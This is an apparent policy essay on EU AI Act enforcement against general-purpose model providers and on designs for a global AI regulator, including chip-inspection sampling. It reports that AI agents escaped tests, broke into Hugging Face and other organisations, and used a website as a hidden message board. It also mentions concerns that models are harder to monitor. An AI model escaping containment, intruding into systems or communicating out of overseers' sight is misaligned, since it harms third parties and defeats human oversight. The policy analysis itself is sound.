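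The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do these things, and no harmonised standard for general-purpose models was available, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show some other way that it complies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code created legal uncertainty.

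The safety chapter leaves the hardest decision to the companies. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, but it also writes the criteria for "acceptable". By Tucker's tests, legislators should set those criteria. Officials can tell a company that its criteria are too loose, but the law gives them no figure to cite, such as the hypothetical 5% limit on hospital break-ins.

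### The powers, in order

The Act lets the Commission start with mild measures and escalate. The table lists the Commission's powers and how it had used them by 6 December 2026.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 providers |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it, with access to source code | None announced |
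| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Tell a provider to comply or to reduce a risk | None announced |
| Withdrawal (Article 93) | Restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it | None announced |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

Before it evaluates a model or demands changes, the Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares one possible outcome to EU competition law, where a company offers commitments, the Commission makes them legally binding, and the case ends without a fine. Such commitments could be the office's most useful tool, because a binding promise about security can take effect years before a court finishes reviewing a fine. But the Commission could also use them to close awkward cases on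 vague terms.

The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million, since 3% of a larger turnover exceeds €15 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion. The Commission can also fine companies that refuse to hand over information or give access to a model. It imposes these fines itself, which avoids the uneven enforcement seen in data protection law, where 27 sets of national authorities are responsible.

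The power to withdraw a model is broader than Tucker's tests would support. The Act sets no time limit on a withdrawal and no measurable trigger, only a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. This lets officials deal with dangers nobody predicted, but it also means that banning a product millions of people use would rest on their judgement and that of a few commissioners. Even so, officials can only close the EU market to a model. They can't stop the developer from running it in California, and they need help from national authorities to take coercive measures inside the EU.

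### August to December 2026

The duties on developers began in August 2025, but for the first year the office could only ask for cooperation. In the last days before its powers took effect, two of the companies it supervises disclosed the kind of incident the Act is meant to prevent. OpenAI said in July that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 31 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained of Europe's "silence".

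The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so, which was quick by the Commission's past standards. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents such companies, had found the office very cooperative until then. Forkast, which dates the requests to 29 August, counted more than 30 recipients and two sets of questions, one on safety and security, the other on copyright and transparency.

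In September, independent security researchers exposed a gap in the reporting system by revealing that OpenAI's agents had targeted an online software registry in May. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The company said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack, but not another case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

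Whether OpenAI broke the law depends on what counts as "serious". The Act's definition covers outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion that harmed nobody might fall outside it. The Code of Practice is stricter, and its signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. OpenAI signed the Code, but violating a voluntary code does not automatically violate the Act. Euractiv inferred that the company was interpreting its duty narrowly.

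On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel what the first requests had covered, including whether models run in environments they can't escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's break-ins. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

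The Commission contacted both companies again in November. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had caused harm, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which suggests that the office's technical staff are keeping up with the research.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could start that month or be delayed until January. Two days later, the Commission had not opened them, and a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

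Formal proceedings would still take a long time to reach a decision. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X, Musk's social network, in December 2023, less than four months after the law's duties began to apply to the platform. It fined X €120 million two years later. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic that moved at the same speed would end around December 2028, when the models involved will be obsolete.

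### Does the Act cover a test?

Lawyers told Euronews that the Act may not cover the two companies' incidents because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes AI that a developer has built and used solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a developer uses for research before release. The companies can therefore argue that the Act did not apply to an unreleased model.

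In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) weighs the arguments on both sides and doubts that the exemptions reach that far. "Sole purpose" implies a model built only for science, which hardly describes a company's flagship model. The Act also distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. Pistillo explains the difference by analogy with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which treats work on a chemical as scientific research if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne a year. On this reading, training a small model to study how deception arises would count as scientific research, but using a company's best model to help build the next one would not.

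Pistillo also argues that a developer puts a model "into service" when its staff in the EU start using it, even if the public can't use it yet. That matters because companies often use models themselves long before they sell them. GPT-4, for example, was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release.

So the Commission's case depends largely on what state each model was in at the time of the break-in:

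- Already on sale: the exemption for testing before release offers little protection.
- In everyday use by the company's staff: the Commission has a reasonable case, though no court has ruled on the point.
- Only ever tested: the exemption probably covers the test itself. But once the company sells the model, it must have managed the risks over the model's whole life, including the period before release, and officials can ask how it did so.

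People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That sounds like the argument one would make about a model that later went on sale.

The Commission could also argue that the agents were being tested in real-world conditions, which Article 2(8) doesn't exempt, because they ended up in real organisations' systems. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Act describes such testing as something a developer does deliberately to gather data, and nobody claims that OpenAI or Anthropic meant their agents to get out.

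Another difficulty is that both break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission's powers began, so the companies can argue that it has no right to fine them for either one. The questions asked in the autumn about current security and monitoring look like a way around this.

The exemption for models under test made sense when such models could do little harm to anyone outside the company developing them. If EU courts interpret it broadly, the AI Office will have no authority over the most capable models during testing, when their developers understand them least.

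### Who checks what the companies declare?

Even where the Act clearly applies, the office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Developers calculate their own training effort, run their own evaluations and decide which incidents are serious. The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to EU leaders in November, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims itself and to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

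The problem is worse for models that anyone can download. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that regulators can't verify what providers of open-source models declare, and that offshore developers face no meaningful consequences for ignoring the EU.

The IAEA had the same weakness in Iraq before 1991. The AI Office's equivalent of a special inspection is the evaluation, and it hasn't announced one yet. Its main protection against a misleading declaration is the chance that somebody else will expose it, as the security researchers did in September. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers to make exposure more likely.

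The AI Office has few staff, which limits its ability to evaluate frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is a useful comparison.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | About 90 technical staff |
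| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million |
| Can it compel a developer? | Yes | No |

The EU staff figures come from Soares and the rest from Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, so the British numbers are a year older and may have changed. In June, Virkkunen said the AI safety team had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). On either count, the two teams that do most of the enforcement have little more than 70 people for over 30 developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, thinks only about 35 people work on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That is sensible, though smaller developers would escape notice more easily.

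The office may get more staff. McNeil described a new team of 38 officials, but according to Soares the Commission has only proposed these posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even with all 38, the office would have fewer people than its critics want. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued for at least 200 in the safety and compliance teams alone.

Pay is only one of the AI Office's hiring problems. Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Applicants must also be EU citizens, and hiring takes months. The British institute lacks the AI Office's legal powers but has more people with the expertise to use them. It can pay above normal civil service rates and recruit almost any nationality, and at least two of the AI Office's people moved there in 2025.

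### Has political pressure worked?

The US government openly dislikes EU fines on American companies. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, it barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The AI Office gained its own powers less than a month later, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) predicted that they would add to the tension.

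European companies also put pressure on the EU. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act, including its rules on general-purpose models. They argued mainly that complicated rules make Europe a worse place to build and invest. During negotiations over the Act, France had similarly argued that it needed softer rules on models to keep French AI independent. Mistral then signed a deal with Microsoft, and one insider described members of the European Parliament as "furious" (Brussels Signal's *French AI push will cost €5 billion a year, report finds* (2024)).

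Legal uncertainty puts companies off. In 2024 Meta held back some of its models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Small developers also find it harder than Google to pay for lawyers. But the AI Act's heaviest duties start at a level of computing that small developers can't afford, and investors put €1.7 billion into Mistral in September 2025, a month after the rules on models took effect. One funding round can't show how much investment there would have been without the Act, and the Act's influence is hard to separate from that of Europe's expensive energy and cautious investors.

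The pressure has clearly affected the law. Rost writes that American lobbying against regulation has influenced the EU's priorities in carrying out the Act, and legislators have postponed the high-risk rules. But they kept the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. This fits pressure from European industry better than from Washington, since the high-risk rules affect thousands of European companies and the model rules mostly affect a few American ones.

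Signs of pressure are much harder to find in the AI Office's own conduct. It sent its first requests within weeks, a month after Trump's threat. It rejected the documents that two American companies volunteered, and asked more questions in November. Its decision to single out OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that its leaders were not trying to avoid a fight with Washington.

The lack of any evaluation, order or fine could reflect political caution, but a small staff and a doubtful legal case would explain it equally well. Four months is also too soon to expect a fine. The timing of the reported proceedings is harder to interpret, because the report came a month after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, a result the Commission hopes will make global rules easier to agree. The Commission's leaders may have waited until Trump was weaker, or officials may have needed that long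 to read the replies.

Requests for information carry little political risk for the Commission. Opening a formal case is public, and the AI Office has no independence from the Commission's leaders, so it can't open one if they object.

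## Could a global AI regulator be insulated from the states that create it?

The AI Office's powers stop at the EU's borders. A global regulator could reach developers everywhere if the governments that host them agreed to create it, pay for it and admit its inspectors. Those governments would also have the most reason to control it afterwards.

### The designs on offer

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe four possible institutions:

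- A Commission on Frontier AI would gather experts to agree on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would write safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that can't afford their own. One precedent is Gavi, which helps poor countries get vaccines.
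- An AI Safety Project would give researchers the models and computing power to work on safety together, much as physicists share the accelerators at CERN.

Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, led a more detailed proposal the same year, *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Under it, an international organisation would certify countries instead of companies. It would check that a country's laws and regulators meet a minimum standard, and the country would then supervise its own developers. Certified countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling advanced chips to those countries. Ho and colleagues compare this kind of pressure to aviation, where a government can keep out flights from countries that fall short of international safety standards.

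The best-known idea is an "IAEA for AI". In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that the most powerful projects would eventually need an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) shows that the comparison still appeals to diplomats.

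Few of these proposals specify who would appoint the regulator's head or approve its budget. Where they don't, the table uses the precedents that each proposal names. It also includes the Technology Stability Board that Canada proposed in September 2026.

| Design | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can overrule it | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Governments choose the experts | Governments, voluntarily | Governments, over the summary's wording | Nobody |
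| Governance organisation | Member states | Member states | Member states | National regulators, perhaps with international checks |
| Collaborative | Board of governments, companies and donors | Donors and members | The same board | Nobody, since it holds its own models |
| Safety project | Council of member states | Member states | The council | Nobody, but developers must lend it models |
| Certification of countries | Member states | Member states | Member states | The organisation audits governments, which inspect companies |
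| IAEA for AI | Board of states | Member states | The board, and the Security Council on penalties | International inspectors |
| Technology Stability Board | Probably its members | Not settled | Any member, if it works by consensus | The board would evaluate models, but its right of access is not settled |

States control nearly every appointment, budget and appeal. In most of these designs, insulation could protect only the staff, as it does at the IAEA.

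### What Canada would copy from the Financial Stability Board

Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired the Financial Stability Board (FSB) when he warned of the "tragedy of the horizon" in 2015. In mid-September 2026 he said that a global "technology stability" body like the FSB would make sense. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed the idea with G7 and G20 counterparts and said that the body would evaluate models before their release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Carney and Solomon have publicly described the body's purpose and the institution it would copy, but not its voting rule, budget or members.

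Testing AI models would go well beyond what the Financial Stability Board (FSB) does, since it has never inspected a bank. It relies on authorities in 24 countries and jurisdictions that already have legal power over banks, and most countries have no equivalent authority for AI. A board that copied only the FSB's committee of officials would therefore currently have few AI regulators to coordinate.

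The FSB's consensus rule would also work badly for model testing, because the American member could block a finding that an American model was dangerous. Canada could avoid this by letting the board's technical staff publish test results without a vote and requiring consensus only for recommendations. This small change would do more to insulate the board than anything Carney and Solomon have announced.

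### September to December 2026

The summer's break-ins made AI a leading subject when the UN General Assembly met in September. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling". The same day, Finland's president published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers from 20 countries and by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The signatories wanted mandatory testing before release, with independent evaluators, and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

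Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa were among the first signatories, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council was. By 22 September, 21 countries had signed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). His government preferred self-regulation, and that month he convened company executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on it. Meanwhile, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on an idea from Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator of American stockbrokers (AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)).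 The day after Trump's speech, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing.

The EU renewed its push for global rules after November's US elections, but the election results may help less than the Commission hopes. Trump remains president until January 2029, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present and a president willing to ratify it. Congress could still pass national testing rules over his veto, but only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

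France took a looser approach. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published on 9 November, participants declared that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone. They committed to building a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, based on existing frameworks. The commitment includes developers as well as officials and researchers, so companies would help write the tests for their own products.

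China has called for a global AI organisation more clearly than most Western governments have, though not for an insulated regulator. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Chinese plans give the UN the central role and emphasise national sovereignty, shared technology and help for developing countries. China also objects to countries using a lead in technology to shut others out, a complaint about American limits on chip exports. Such an organisation could spread AI and agree on standards, but China hasn't offered to let the organisation's staff into Chinese data centres.

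*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Brookings, 2026) describes the United States and China moving further apart. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney met Xi Jinping on 17 November and the next day called for coordinated oversight, including methods of monitoring and shared lessons from incidents. In its official account of the meeting, Canada promised more cooperation but gave no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026).

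On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree by the following year on a framework backed by independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon said the world needed the Technology Stability Board very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). Britain may have the best chance to act on these calls because it takes over the G20 presidency for 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) urges Britain to use the presidency to seek global guardrails, but adds that it needs the support of the United States and China.

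### Will powerful states bind themselves?

The United States is unlikely to welcome international inspectors, since it has opposed even a scientific panel that only gives advice. When the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States voted against.

Great powers have accepted strong treaties before, usually when the rules bound other countries more tightly, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar AI treaty might stop smaller states and criminals from getting dangerous models, and the United States and China could both want that. But the developers most in need of supervision are in those two countries.

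Certification is another option, because it could begin without either power. Suppose an American developer earns $50 billion a year, 30% of it in certified countries, and meeting the standard would cost $6 billion. Staying out would lose the developer $15 billion in sales, so joining makes commercial sense. In this example, joining would be worthwhile whenever certified countries provided more than 12% of the developer's revenue.

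A threat to exclude a model from the market has to be believable, but governments would be reluctant to carry it out if their hospitals and banks already used the model. Lost sales also won't persuade a government that thinks AI could decide a war, which is partly why Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI.

Countries that fear dependence could also build their own models. Uppsala University (2026) published a proposal for mid-sized economies to pool their computing power, energy, researchers and data. Success would give them bargaining power but add another competitor to the race. Aguirre, who runs the campaign group Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license developers now, without waiting for a global body, and exclude those that can't meet basic safety requirements.

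Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress might become possible only in a crisis. Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By December the break-in had led to several declarations but no institution with powers. It killed nobody, so a worse incident might have more effect, but waiting for one would mean relying on a disaster that changes minds without being too large to recover from.

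### Can inspectors count chips the way they count uranium?

The nuclear comparison is weakest for inspections. Inspectors can measure uranium's enrichment, which distinguishes the fuel for most power stations (3–5%) from bomb material (about 90%). No comparable measurement distinguishes an AI model that finds software flaws to fix them from one that finds them to attack. Thieves can also copy a model's files onto a few hard drives and leave the original in place, whereas stolen plutonium would be missing from the inventory.

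Training is easier to see. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses around 150 megawatts, as much as a small city, and only a few companies can make the chips. Yonadav Shavit set out a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a full record of how it trained each model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that the fingerprints match the declared training.
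4. Governments track sales of chips, so that inspectors know where to look.

Sampling reduces the number of chips inspectors need to check. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips, and a developer uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden training run. A random sample of n chips has a 0.9ⁿ chance of missing the run, so inspectors who check 29 chips have a 95% chance of catching it.

Chip inspections become less effective as AI improves. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of chips fell at the same rate, the same run would need 1,000 chips after two years and 100 after four. To have the same chance of detecting it, inspectors would have to check about 300 chips after two years and about 3,000 after four. Counting chips can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability,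 but probably for no more than a few years.

Inspecting a sample of declared chips would also miss a training run on undeclared ones, just as the IAEA's inspections of declared sites missed Iraq's secret programme. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024.

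Governments may also refuse inspections to protect secrets. Ho and colleagues point out that verification talks were difficult for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons, partly to protect the secrets of its biotechnology companies. AI developers would make the same argument more convincingly, because a stolen model can be used immediately. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated checks could let inspectors confirm facts about a training run without seeing the model.

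### Would a scientific panel play down the danger?

The IPCC's 2021 assessment drew on 234 scientists from 66 countries and about 14,000 papers, but governments approved its summary line by line. Critics worry that a similar AI panel would publish only what the most reluctant government could accept.

The IPCC's record gives them some support. In 2012 Stefan Rahmstorf and two colleagues found that sea level had risen by about 3.2 millimetres a year, 60% faster than the IPCC's best estimate, while its temperature projections had been about right. But the panel has also overstated a danger. Its 2007 report wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, though the claim was not in the summary that governments had approved.

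One benefit of line-by-line approval is that a government finds it harder to dismiss a report after accepting every sentence. Amendments must also agree with the underlying science. But Ho and colleagues warn that AI has less science to hold governments to. An assessment that takes years would also describe models that companies had already replaced.

The UN's AI panel avoids some of these problems. Its members serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments, and it issued a strong warning in September. Governments could easily grant this freedom because they can ignore the panel's conclusions.

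### Could the regulator become the danger?

A regulator strong enough to stop the largest companies and states from building dangerous AI would itself be very powerful. People who dislike one country's rules can vote against them or move abroad, but they could do neither under a single world authority. Follesdal and Hix's objection to benevolent rulers is therefore stronger against a global regulator.

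In 1946 the United States proposed a similar regulator for nuclear energy. Under its Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, and the permanent members of the Security Council could not have vetoed punishments. This authority would have been far better insulated than the IAEA. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working, and governments settled for the weaker IAEA a decade later.

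This worry applies most to the Frontier AI Collaborative. Ho and colleagues suggest that a well-governed Collaborative could use its technology to repair security flaws, detect misuse and monitor whether others obey the rules. It would then own some of the world's best models and police everyone else's. They see a different danger, that sharing advanced AI widely would also spread its harmful uses, and they propose excluding states likely to use it for violence, which would leave a smaller group in control.

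Even a body that only carried out inspections would attract people who wanted to misuse it. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the country's military. An AI inspectorate with copies of every leading model would be a far more valuable target for spies.

Defenders reply that a few companies and two governments already hold this power, with little outside control, so a regulator could spread it more widely. This is persuasive if the regulator can't use the models for its own purposes. Its designers could separate inspection from development, keep models on the developers' machines during tests, and make the regulator's powers expire unless legislatures renewed them. These limits would make the regulator slower and easier to obstruct, but they are reasonable because voters couldn't remove it.

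### Easy to create, hard to insulate

Governments can very quickly set up a networked body, which links national authorities and has little power of its own. G20 leaders created the FSB at their London summit in April 2009 by enlarging an existing forum, and no parliament had to ratify a treaty. The IAEA's statute took effect three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed the agency in a December 1953 speech.

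The features that make a networked body quick to create also expose it to pressure from its member states. No treaty fixes its mandate, and officials on loan from governments may hesitate to embarrass the employer they expect to return to. Members can also leave fairly easily. In January 2026, Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations, including the IPCC.

How easily states can leave a regulator matters as much as any rule on terms or removal. The ECB's independence survives disputes with member governments because they can escape its decisions only by giving up the euro. A government that disliked an AI inspector could simply withdraw, as North Korea did from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Insulation would therefore last only if membership brought something that governments didn't want to lose. Ho and colleagues suggest making access to advanced AI or computing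 power conditional on taking part. The United States would be the hardest member to keep this way, since its own companies already supply both.

A weak body can still gain some independence in practice. Lall found that staff of international organizations gain freedom when their work is technical and outside partners will defend them. In November 2024 ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, launched a network of AI safety institutes to work together on testing. If such a network published its methods and results, a government that suppressed an awkward finding would damage its reputation somewhat. That protection would be weakest, and most needed, in a dispute over a model of great military or commercial value.

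### What an ambitious regulator would need

A body that did its own inspections would need versions of models without the usual safeguards and permission to give them extra training, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out. It would also need logs of how companies use models internally before release, and the right, which METR lacked at Anthropic, to publish its evidence without the developer's consent.

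The regulator would also need its own chips, because a developer that supplies the computing power for a test can limit how many attempts the testers make, and too few attempts can make a model look safer than it is. It would need a register of large data centres and advanced chip sales, and the right to visit unlisted sites.

Staffing may be the hardest part. The IAEA employs about 2,500 people, several times as many as the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute combined. A global regulator that borrowed experts from companies would risk being captured by them, and one that borrowed experts from governments would weaken the ban on instructions. Hiring permanent staff would avoid both problems, but the regulator would have to pay salaries closer to what the companies offer.

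An insulated regulator would need money that no government can withhold. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, earns more than 90% of its income from fees for services such as international patent applications, so it depends little on its members' contributions. A levy on advanced chips could fund an AI regulator in a similar way. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sold about $115 billion of data-centre products in the year to January 2025, and 1% of that would have been more than twice the IAEA's regular budget. The industry would pay for its own regulator, as in many national systems, but developers couldn't choose a lenient inspector as they could in Hadfield's market of private regulators. Collecting the levy would require the cooperation of the United States, where Nvidia is based.
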